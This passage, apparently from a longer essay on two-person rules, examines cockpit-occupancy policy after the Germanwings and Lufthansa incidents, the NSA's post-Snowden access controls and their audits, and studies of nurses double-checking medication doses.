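Lubitz seems to have practised on that morning's outbound flight from Düsseldorf to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the autopilot's target altitude was set to 100 feet, the lowest setting, first for three seconds and later for most of two minutes. Nobody outside the cockpit had reason to notice, because the aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions. The aircraft transmitted its target altitude by radar, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. The setting returned to a normal value two seconds before the captain rang to re-enter.

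On the return flight the aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet, and the captain told Lubitz that he was stepping out. The BEA reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain opens the door and leaves |
| 9:30:53 | Lubitz changes the target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 |
| 9:33:47 | A controller asks about the aircraft's altitude and gets no answer |
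| 9:34:31 | The buzzer sounds for one second |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 9:37:13 | A muffled voice asks for someone to open the door |
| 9:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

When the buzzer sounded, the aircraft was still above 25,000 feet, six and a half minutes before impact. Lubitz could have disabled the keypad for all that time by moving the switch to LOCK twice, and the emergency code would not have worked. The crew could not break down the door, which was built to resist forced entry. Lubitz had not fainted, since the voice recorder picked up his breathing until seven seconds before impact and he changed the target speed several times during the descent.

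Neither the people on the ground nor those in the cabin could stop the descent. Controllers called the aircraft on several frequencies, and a French fighter took off seven minutes after the crash. An aircraft cannot be safely stopped in mid-air, so the crew had only until the end of the descent to act.

Giving captains a code that always works would have saved Flight 9525, but it could have endangered a JetBlue flight in March 2012, when the dangerous pilot was outside the door. The captain of that flight began to talk incoherently about religion and told his first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. After he left the cockpit, the first officer had an attendant bring in an off-duty captain who was on board. When the captain ran back and tried to enter his code, the first officer asked the passengers to restrain him, and they held him down until the aircraft landed in Texas. No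 lock can detect which of two authorised pilots has become the threat, which is probably the best reason for leaving the door alone and changing who is in the cockpit.

### Two people in the cockpit, for two years

American airlines already required that when a pilot left the cockpit, another crew member lock the door and stay inside until the pilot came back. India had required the same after a 2010 incident in which an Air India captain could not get back in while his co-pilot struggled to control the aircraft, according to The Tribune's *Aviation after flydubai scare*. European rules let a pilot stay in the cockpit alone, though Ryanair sent in an attendant anyway.

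Two days after the crash, Carsten Spohr, chief executive of Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, said the company saw no reason to change its policy. The aviation news service AIN reported that the group adopted the American procedure the next day. EASA recommended it the same day, as a temporary measure while the French investigation continued.

EASA's task force advised in July 2015 that airlines keep the two-person recommendation and review it after twelve months. A German government task force concluded in November that it increased safety, although the pilots' and flight attendants' unions on the same body suggested abolishing it. But the BEA's report of March 2016 recommended neither new doors nor a compulsory second person. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reported the investigators' reason, that no system could stop threats from both inside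 and outside the cockpit. This is true of a lock, but it is a weaker argument against a second person, who can decide whom to let in.

Early in 2016 EASA surveyed about 3,800 people in airlines and aviation organisations. Most thought the two-person cockpit measure was ineffective and bad for safety overall, according to E24's *Lufthansa vraker regel*, a Norwegian report. That summer EASA told airlines to assess the risks and decide for themselves. In *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, Claros (2016) called the new guidance "kind of loose" and pointed out that only some aircraft have a spare cockpit seat that is easy to reach.

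German airlines announced in April 2017 that they were dropping the two-person cockpit rule. Swiss followed from 1 May with the approval of its national regulator, as did the rest of the Lufthansa group. Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule* reported that the Swiss pilots' union welcomed the decision and said that politicians and the public had pressed for the rule. Australia, which had made the practice compulsory on larger aircraft, left the decision to airlines in 2018.

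### Testing the airlines' reasons

The airlines' main argument was that outsiders are the greater danger. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports the German Aviation Association's figures of 1,074 hijackings and only four pilot suicides since 1931. The comparison is poor because 70 of those 86 years came before the reinforced doors, and because many hijackers of the time wanted a ransom or a flight to another country, while a pilot who crashes on purpose usually kills everyone on board. The figure of four suicides also looks low, since the BEA lists at least five crashes, including Germanwings, that a pilot caused deliberately or while mentally ill, and two more whose causes investigators couldn't establish.

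Any risk the two-person cockpit rule adds comes from the door being open a few seconds longer. The airlines published no estimate of that risk, and even accurate hijacking totals wouldn't measure it.

The two-person rule plausibly adds some risk. The association argued that it made crews open the door more often and more obviously, and Swiss said it led to "more and longer openings". Even without the rule, a lavatory break needs at least two openings, one to leave and one to return. If the attendant goes in as the pilot comes out, the number need not rise, but each opening takes longer than the three seconds the Germanwings captain needed. An attacker in the front rows might also learn that an attendant walking forward means the door is about to open.

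The best evidence against this worry is that nothing of the kind seems to have happened. After years of the practice in many countries, EASA's task force knew of no incident caused by cabin crew in the cockpit, and the American regulator told it the same. This record is encouraging, but it can't settle the matter, because such incidents and lockout crashes are both very rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that airlines with the rule had made 100 million flights without an intruder getting in during a swap. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million. Two lockout crashes in 200 million flights without the rule would be a rate of one in 100 million.

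A second barrier would remove much of the objection. The BEA describes an airline that closes a panel across the front of the cabin before a pilot comes out, which keeps passengers out of the lavatory and galley while the cockpit door is open. The panel alone would not have stopped Lubitz, who could still have locked the door behind it, but combined with a second person in the cockpit it would protect against threats from both the cabin and the cockpit. The United States is introducing secondary barriers on new airliners after a one-year delay, and European pilots want them too, according to CAPA's *European Cockpit Association calls for secondary cockpit barriers on aircraft*.

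The airlines also worried about giving more people access to the cockpit. This seems to be their weakest objection, since attendants already go in. One spent three and a half minutes chatting with both pilots during the climb out of Barcelona. The rule does leave an attendant with only one pilot, who might be easier to overpower than two. Some airlines dealt with that by screening crew further and excluding temporary staff.

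Some of the more ordinary objections to the two-person rule are stronger. *Australia eases Germanwings two-person cockpit rule* (Creedy, 2018) reported that Australia's regulator found the second person could distract the pilot or knock a switch. The rule also takes an attendant out of the cabin just as meal service starts, because pilots like to take their breaks once the aircraft reaches cruising height. An attendant in the cockpit can't help passengers in an emergency. The rule has these drawbacks on nearly every flight, but it may be of benefit only once in many millions of flights.

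### Could an attendant have stopped him?

A flight attendant probably could not have won a fight over the controls. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain who had schizophrenia pushed the nose down at 164 feet. His co-pilot pulled back but couldn't overcome him, and the aircraft fell into the sea short of the runway. A co-pilot was also present in 1994 when a Royal Air Maroc captain flew into the ground. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, before cockpits had reinforced doors, the captain got back into the cockpit during a dive and repeatedly asked the relief co-pilot to pull up with him, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. Egypt disputes that the relief co-pilot meant to crash, and the BEA says nobody could determine his reasons.

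An attendant in the cockpit of Flight 9525 would have had an easier job than the trained pilots who failed in those other cockpits, where an attendant would hardly have done better. The autopilot flew the ten-minute descent, and a handle on the inside of the door unlocks it mechanically. The attendant might not have understood the altitude setting, and Lubitz could have claimed that controllers had ordered the descent, but he could not easily have explained why the captain was hammering on the door. Once the hammering began, he would have had to use force to keep the attendant from the handle, perhaps while flying the aircraft.

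Lubitz also waited until he was alone in the cockpit, on both the outbound flight and the return. This suggests a witness might have deterred him, at least that day, but he might have found another method on another flight.

On 30 September 2026, a co-pilot allegedly attacked his captain on a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv, and the Boeing 737 went into a rapid descent. The injured captain managed to open the cockpit door, and passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. The captain survived because he could let other people in, which gives some support to the idea that opening the door matters more than strength. The Tribune notes that a rule against leaving one pilot alone does nothing to prevent an attack when both are already inside. Saudi and Emirati investigators have yet to establish exactly what happened.

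### Ten minutes over Spain

The debate about the two-person rule had mostly concerned pilots who might crash a plane deliberately. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the captain left the cockpit to use the lavatory. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. Spain's accident investigation agency, CIAIAC, published its findings in May 2025 in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024).

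For the first 46 seconds, the co-pilot's body moved the controls, switching off one of the flight control computers, changing the weather radar's mode and pressing the right rudder pedal with 488 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. The aircraft banked five degrees and the autopilot corrected it, according to Volný's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, a Czech account of the investigation. The autopilot had disconnected in two of three comparable cases, but in those cases another pilot was sitting alongside and took over.

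Nobody knew that anything was wrong. A controller called three times without an answer, then heard another Lufthansa crew on the next sector's frequency and assumed it was the missing one. When the captain came back, he tried the ordinary code five times, thinking he had mistyped it or the co-pilot was busy. He entered the emergency code only after an attendant had called on the intercom. Before the code's timer ran out, the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door by hand.

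The two flights ran to almost the same clock:

| Time since the door closed | Germanwings, 2015 | Lufthansa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble begins | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |
| First request to enter | 4 min 4 s | 7 min 57 s |
| Emergency code | none recorded | 10 min 22 s |
| Outcome | impact at 10 min 39 s | captain back at 10 min 34 s |

The Lufthansa captain took about ten minutes to return to his seat, roughly as long as the Germanwings aircraft took to reach the ground. He landed safely in Madrid because the autopilot had stayed on. Using the emergency code sooner would have saved about two minutes. An attendant in the cockpit could have saved most of the ten minutes by opening the door and calling him out of the lavatory.

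The emergency code might also have failed. In notes on a copy of the report at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, Dieter Scholz pointed out that the radar control the co-pilot knocked is just in front of the door switch. If the co-pilot had knocked the switch to LOCK, the keypad would have stopped working even though nobody had decided to keep the captain out.

CIAIAC concluded that the incident showed the benefit of a second authorised person in the cockpit. It recommended that EASA further assess the risks of leaving one pilot alone behind a secured door, but did not ask for a compulsory rule, according to the summary *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) noted that Lufthansa had required an attendant in the cockpit until it decided that the practice did not improve safety.

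### The regulator returns to the rule

EASA responded on 18 May 2026 with a bulletin, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), which recommends that at least two authorised people, including a pilot at the controls, be in the cockpit throughout the flight. The bulletin cites the Lufthansa and Germanwings flights, a Transavia incident in 2012 and the 2013 crash of a LAM Mozambique airliner, in which the recorders again picked up someone knocking on the door during the descent.

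Sweden's regulator, Transportstyrelsen, reminded airlines in *Nyheter för flygbolag maj 2026* (2026) that the recommendation is not binding. An airline can keep its current practice if it documents a risk assessment and satisfies its national authority that the practice is just as safe. The bulletin also exempts aircraft with no spare cockpit seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

Several of the conditions address objections raised in 2017. The second person operates the door and must know when to raise the alarm, but may not sit in a pilot's seat, where they could bump the controls by accident. Cabin crew who fill this role need training and more than a year's experience with the airline, and the senior attendant should stay in the cabin. Pilots are to give notice of their breaks so that the door is open as briefly as possible.

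EASA says that experience in countries where the rule is compulsory, including the United States, China and Japan, has revealed no risks that outweigh that of a pilot stuck outside the cockpit. The bulletin gives no figures for this, and similar reassurance was available in 2015. However, the rule is now meant to handle a pilot's incapacitation rather than a deliberate crash. A pilot having a seizure doesn't lie to the attendant or fight for the door handle, so the attendant is much more likely to succeed than against someone like Lubitz. EASA had also just finished a three-year study of flying airliners with fewer pilots. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the study found present cockpits could not adequately make up for the incapacity or fatigue of a lone pilot. The same concern applies to a lavatory break, which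 is a short period of single-pilot flying.

### Why sick pilots keep quiet

In 2016 and 2017 regulators and airlines hoped to detect illness in pilots before they flew, but Lubitz's history shows how hard that is. EASA's conditions for dropping the two-person rule included psychological assessment of pilots and constant access to psychological help, E24 reported.

The co-pilot had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, while training. The authorities knew and gave him a medical certificate with a waiver that would lapse if the illness returned. It seems to have returned in December 2014, five months after his last examination and eight months before his certificate expired. He saw several private doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis on 10 March 2015 and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. None of them told the authorities, and German rules did not make clear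 when public safety overrode a patient's privacy. Some doctors signed him off work, but he did not pass on all the sick notes to Germanwings. Investigators interviewed pilots and instructors who had flown with him recently, and none had noticed anything wrong.

The system therefore relied on Lubitz to report himself, and he had strong reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would make a single payment of €58,799. After repaying the loan, he would have had less than €18,000 and no flying career at the age of 27. In an email that December, he wrote that his waiver was making it hard to buy insurance against lost income. A pilot in that position will almost certainly be grounded if he reports his illness, while on most days nothing happens if he hides it. Someone with a psychotic illness may also be the person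 least able to judge whether he is fit to fly.

Lubitz was not the first pilot to hide treatment. In 1996 a British Airways first officer became "frightened of the altitude" on the way to Milan, and the captain diverted to Lyon. The first officer later admitted taking psychotropic medication he had not declared.

The BEA made eleven recommendations, most of them about these incentives. It called for better evaluation of pilots with mental health problems, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, help for pilots who lose their licences, and support programmes. EASA proposed psychological evaluation before a pilot enters service, drug and alcohol tests, a European database of pilots' medical data, and support from fellow pilots. By 2018 the European Union had adopted rules on assessment before employment, support programmes and alcohol testing.

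An assessment before Lubitz was hired would have come too early, and an alcohol test would not have detected his illness. A clear duty on doctors to report might well have grounded him in the two weeks after the diagnosis of 10 March. But pilots who know that their doctors must report them may stop seeing doctors, and then nobody learns of the illness. Support programmes and proper income insurance avoid that problem by reducing what pilots lose if they disclose an illness, but they work only if pilots believe that asking for help won't end their careers.

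None of this would have caught the Lufthansa co-pilot, who had a valid, unrestricted certificate and did not know that he had a seizure disorder. *Single Pilot Operations?*, by Malta's accident investigation bureau (BAAI), argues that medical examinations can't eliminate sudden incapacity and that airlines should therefore consider having a second authorised person in the cockpit. In 2017 German airlines offered closer mental health checks in place of that person, but such checks work only if someone has noticed the illness and is willing to report it.

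## The NSA after Edward Snowden: fewer administrators with less access

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and relies on system administrators to run its networks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges, gave journalists many of the agency's secret documents. The NSA responded by requiring a second person for sensitive tasks, promising to cut the number of people with wide access, and making it harder to copy files. Three years later, auditors found that the agency had carried out only some of these measures and couldn't show that it had fewer privileged users than before.

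### From need-to-know to need-to-share

Intelligence agencies call their version of least privilege "need-to-know", and the attacks of September 2001 made it look dangerous. The CIA learned in early 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it linked to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, a few weeks before he helped hijack an airliner. The commission that investigated the attacks blamed agencies for keeping information from each other, and in 2004 it urged them to adopt a culture of "need-to-share".

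Agencies then opened databases to far more people. The State Department put diplomatic cables on a secret military network, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 of them, along with military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning was not an administrator, but the network gave ordinary analysts access to the cables, and her workstation let her copy them onto discs.

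Snowden benefited from the same openness but also had special privileges. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, testified that Snowden had exploited both his access as a network administrator and the information-sharing measures introduced after 2001 (Washington Times, 2013). The Department of Defense Inspector General, who later audited the NSA's reforms, put the number of documents he took in Hawaii between August 2012 and May 2013 at about 1.5 million. That figure is uncertain because officials had earlier admitted that they didn't know how many files he took.

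In SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*, Lonny Anderson, the agency's chief technology officer, said that Snowden used his administrator privileges to see a small part of what he took, but that they mattered more for getting the documents out, which an ordinary user could not have done.

Colleagues may have unwittingly helped Snowden. The Cipher Brief's *Edward Snowden's Access to Secrets*, by someone whose team he joined in April 2013, cites a congressional finding that he copied internal web pages, searched other users' network drives and talked co-workers into giving him their credentials. He disclosed mostly presentations and training material, and little or no raw intelligence. According to an NSA memo described in The Commercial Dispatch's *NSA leaker Snowden copied co-worker's password*, one civilian employee admitted letting Snowden use his digital certificate, and Snowden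 copied the man's password without his knowledge. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking anyone into sharing them.

If the memo is right, a two-person rule might not have stopped Snowden. A colleague willing to lend him a certificate would probably also have approved a plausible request to move some files. Defense One (2014) reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that "our whole system is based on personal trust".

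### What the agency promised in 2013

Lyman noted that the NSA apparently had no two-person rule for highly classified information before Snowden, and criticised the nuclear regulator for lacking one too. After the leaks, Alexander announced "a two-man rule", new passwords and a system for tracking what administrators did and took, according to Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job*. Anderson told reporters that the agency had moved its remaining facilities for copying data to removable devices into areas under two-person control. WGBH's *Officials* (2013) quotes him as saying that anyone with an administrator's privileges was "not going to do anything alone." The agency also planned to tag sensitive documents so that its systems could limit who opened each one.

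In August 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators, mostly contractors, by about 90 percent. Machines would take over much of the work of transferring data and securing networks, and he expected them to be faster and safer. According to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013), the agency said it had made these plans before the leaks, which only sped them up.

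In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), the security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that an agency with so much computing power would always need thousands of trusted administrators, and that some of them would become whistleblowers.

Even if the automation worked, the benefit would depend on what the remaining administrators could reach. As an invented example, suppose that each of 1,000 administrators has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, and that each leak would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 100 = 10 a year. With 100 administrators, it falls to 1 if none of them gains access. But if each now manages ten times as many systems and a leak would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10 again, with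 leaks rarer but much larger.

The plan also focused on administrators, although analysts had broad read access too. Dark Reading pointed out that Snowden described his last job as "infrastructure analyst". Removing administrators would not have restricted access to the shared drives and internal web pages he searched.

### What the auditors found

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The agency had drawn up 40 measures under the name Secure the Net, and in June 2015 told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. The auditors chose seven they thought especially important for controlling privileged users. Between January and July 2016 they visited the agency's headquarters, its Texas and Utah sites and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

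| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove privileges they did not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require administrators to log in with two separate proofs of identity | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
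| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The tiers were probably the most useful success, because they limit how much damage one administrator can do. The two-person rule was weaker. The sites followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the data centres, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, no guidance on managing the keys, and too little oversight of people once they were inside. If two people enter a room together and then separate to do different jobs, an unlocked rack gives each of them unsupervised access.

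The NSA claimed to have reduced the number of privileged users in July 2013, but it had not known how many there were before the leaks. Officials said they had kept the names in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency removed the privileges of some users and made them apply again by email with a justification. It treated the number it approved as proof that the total had fallen, but the auditors thought that number should have been the starting point for a reduction. The number of privileged users then kept rising.

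The missing spreadsheet mattered because no one can verify a cut without an accurate starting count. If a hypothetical agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users and approves 700 after making everyone reapply, it can report a 30 percent cut. But if it actually started with 650, the number has risen. Anderson had claimed a 30 percent cut in privileged access, and the auditors repeatedly asked for before-and-after figures without getting them. The counts are redacted in the public version of the audit, so outsiders also can't tell how close the NSA came to Alexander's target.

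The same thing happened with the people allowed to move data on removable media. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the agency made everyone apply, found that the number of applicants was lower than its unsupported estimate, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved people rose over the following year.

*Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (Savage, 2017) recounts that Gregory Smithberger, the agency's chief information officer, accepted the recommendations but called the progress a "good news" story. He told the auditors that the agency had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody could eliminate every insider threat. Urgency is a good excuse for imperfect measures in the summer of 2013, but a poor one for reporting a measure as complete without the figures to support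 it. The agency also did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016.

Nine years after Alexander announced the two-person rule, the NSA still had not implemented it properly. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency's own inspector general had found the rule badly implemented in data centres and equipment rooms. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) reported the same finding, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated it. Newer reports list old recommendations only by number, so it is unclear whether the agency has since fixed the problem.

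Monitoring also had gaps. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), one system holding surveillance data sent nothing to the central audit log for about 18 months, and about six months of those records were permanently lost. The report described considerable improvement in the agency's information security over the previous year, but outside auditors concluded that the security programme did not meet the government's definition of effective as of May 2025.

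### Would a second person have stopped the later leaks?

Harold Martin, an intelligence contractor, took home 50 terabytes of confidential data from the NSA and other agencies. Prosecutors charged him in August 2016, the month the inspector general finished the audit. He had been taking material for about two decades, much of it before the two-person rule existed. Requiring a second person at every download might have stopped the digital copying, but Martin also took paper documents, which only searches at the exits would have caught.

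In May 2017, Reality Winner, a linguist working for an NSA contractor in Georgia, printed a single report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to a news website. A two-person rule for administrators did not apply to her, because she was not an administrator. The agency could have required approval for every printout, but approvers would probably have approved them all, including hers, without close scrutiny. Records of who had printed the report led investigators to her within days, and she was sentenced to about five years in prison. The records did not prevent the leak, but they may deter others.

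Jack Teixeira worked outside the NSA, maintaining computer systems for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. His clearance let him read intelligence unrelated to that job. He typed out secrets for an online chat group and later posted photographs of printed documents, until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. Having a second person present whenever he printed might have prevented the photographs, but not leaks of what he remembered or wrote down by hand. His supervisors had already seen him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but they didn't remove his access. Because they had already noticed the danger, removing access he didn't need would have done more than adding another observer.

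A two-person rule for administrators was more likely to stop Snowden than any of these other leakers, because he needed special privileges to get files out in bulk. A rule covering all removable media might also have stopped Manning and partly stopped Martin.

### What narrower access costs

After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military network. That closed the route Manning had used, but it also cut off analysts who needed the cables. In his reply to the 2016 audit, Smithberger described a similar conflict at the NSA, which was trying to restrict access while adapting its systems to a computing environment shared by all the intelligence agencies. Policymakers had justified that environment by the need to share information.

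The army, like the FBI, had scattered records that obscured the danger posed by Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman. Amy Zegart, speaking at the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, explained that army units kept local files on their soldiers' problems but threw them away when a soldier moved. Hasan's colleagues had called him a ticking time bomb, yet his commanders at Fort Hood had no file recording the earlier complaints.

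The delays these restrictions cause are harder to measure. Privileged users lost some time in 2013 when they had to justify their access again, and an administrator who must find a partner before repairing a server loses more. Automation avoids much of that waiting, but whoever controls the software can change many machines at once, so a mistake or a malicious instruction can affect more machines than one administrator could have changed by hand.

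No one has a reliable total for the harm done by sharing too little intelligence or by leaks. Failing to connect pieces of intelligence can lead to thousands of deaths, as it may have done in 2001, while a leak can expose agents and ruin years of work. An analyst looking for a connection may need any one of a million documents, but hardly any job requires copying all of them. Limits on bulk copying, together with tags on the most sensitive files, should therefore prevent much of the harm from leaks with little effect on sharing.

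### Whether the leaks were a failure

In a summary of its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden's disclosures did "tremendous damage" to national security and that the NSA had still not done enough to prevent another leak. It cited a Defense Department review that had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them involving the department's capabilities. It warned that American troops would face greater risk if Russia or China had the information. It also said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow. Snowden called the report a "parade of falsity" and "accidentally exonerating", according to Common Dreams' *House Intel Report 'Accidentally Exonerating,' Says Snowden* (2016).

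His defenders point to what the documents revealed, and Schneier called leaking "the civil disobedience of our age". The NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. Congress voted to end the bulk collection a month later. Alexander had said in 2013 that nobody at the agency had knowingly broken the law. That may be true, but then the agency could have continued in good faith with a programme the court found unlawful if nobody had leaked it.

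The committee considers the controls a failure because Snowden got the documents out. His defenders see a more serious failure earlier, when secrecy kept the public and most of the courts from examining the phone programme. They disagree about L in the earlier formula, the loss if the act succeeds. Some would say L was negative for the phone records, meaning that their disclosure was a net benefit.

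The disagreement is narrower than it seems. The first newspaper story about the phone records relied on a single court order, so someone can believe that publishing the order was right and that taking 1.5 million documents was reckless. Limits on bulk copying would have prevented most of the damage that worries the committee, and an employee could still have exposed one unlawful programme.

Employees can also complain internally, if they trust the agency not to punish them. In the six months to September 2025, the NSA's inspector general closed eight investigations into alleged retaliation against whistleblowers and upheld one. In that case, two employees, one of them senior, had reassigned a colleague who reported concerns and cancelled the colleague's bonus. The other seven complaints may have been unfounded, or retaliation may be hard to prove. Contractors such as Snowden had weaker legal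 protection than government staff in 2013, which gave him less reason to complain internally.

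## Hospital double checks: what a second checker catches

It is hard to tell how well two-person rules work at missile bases or the NSA, because hardly anyone attempts the acts the rules exist to stop. Hospitals have much better data because nurses make mistakes with medicines every day, many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain doses, and researchers can watch the checks and count the errors that get through. These studies give the best available estimate of q, the chance that the second person fails, at least for honest mistakes. That chance seems to be a good deal higher than hospital managers assume.

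### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. Each millilitre contains 50 milligrams, so the child needs 3.6 millilitres. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 6.3 millilitres.

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart, calculates a dose of 3.6 millilitres and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her that the child weighs 21 kilograms and needs 6.3 millilitres. The second nurse checks the multiplication, finds it correct and signs. Priming turns one nurse's mistake into a common-cause failure, because both nurses work from the same wrong weight.

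A fully independent check may be impossible on a ward. The second nurse usually knows whose work she is checking and may trust it for that reason, as Koyama and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019).

### What happens on the wards

In 2016 researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how they had checked it then compared the dose with the patient's records.

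Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and a flow chart explained how to do one. Nurses did one for 36 of those doses, or 1 percent. They did primed checks for 92.5 percent and an incomplete check or none for the rest. The researchers discussed these results in the Hospital + Healthcare article *Outdated, overused and ineffective* and questioned whether hospitals should keep requiring the checks.

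The mandatory checks made no visible difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates sound more alarming than they are, because they count any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers estimated that a check lowered the odds of an error by 11 percent. The uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few.

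Checks that nurses chose to make were associated with fewer errors. Policy didn't require a check for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked a colleague to check 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 checked doses and 37 per 100 unchecked doses. Less experienced nurses asked more often, so perhaps nurses asked when they had doubts and their colleagues took the question seriously. But the checks weren't assigned at random, and nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time.

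Other studies of double checks are inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2018 and found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checks or how often nurses did them. They rated only three as good quality. One, from a Finnish hospital, found that double checking was associated with 56 percent lower odds of an error. Another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

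The largest trial among them covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients in Australia. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. The trial also relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors. A later trial of insulin injections had a worse flaw. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched patient records for the other group's errors.

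The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied to the review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, since researchers had mostly tested primed checks or hadn't recorded which kind the nurses did.

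### A trial of independent checks

A trial published in March 2026 finally tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in pairs in two-hour simulations, giving medicines among which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair worked under both systems, in random order. The nurses detected the following shares of the errors:

| Experience | One nurse checking | Two nurses checking independently |
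|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse reduced missed errors, but by much less than it would have if the two checks were independent. A nurse checking alone missed about 34 percent of the errors. If a second nurse had missed 34 percent of what was left, the pair would have missed about 11 percent. Pairs actually missed 22 percent, so adding the second nurse removed only a third of the errors that would otherwise have got through. In the earlier formula, q was about 0.66, compared with 0.2 in the invented example.

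Some of that shortfall may come from errors that are hard for anyone to spot, but some came from the nurses relying on each other. Those with under five years' experience detected 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. Their detection rate appeared to fall from 73 percent alone to 67 percent in pairs. That drop could be chance, but there was no sign of a gain.

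The 0.66 figure applies to nurses in a simulation who were looking for honest mistakes. It could be higher on a busy ward or against a malicious insider.

### Why each nurse relies on the other

Each nurse has a reason to be less careful, because the first knows that somebody will check the dose again and the second knows that a trained colleague has already checked it. Suppose a nurse who feels solely responsible misses 10 percent of errors. If working in a pair makes each nurse miss 35 percent, the two together miss about 12 percent even if their lapses are independent, which is more than the one nurse would miss alone.

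Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, put 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation with two planted errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs that had to double-check, 33 percent caught the wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of the others. All the double-checking pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the two groups handled different medicines, and nurses may simply be more careful with insulin, which the double-checking group had. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a doubt and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along.

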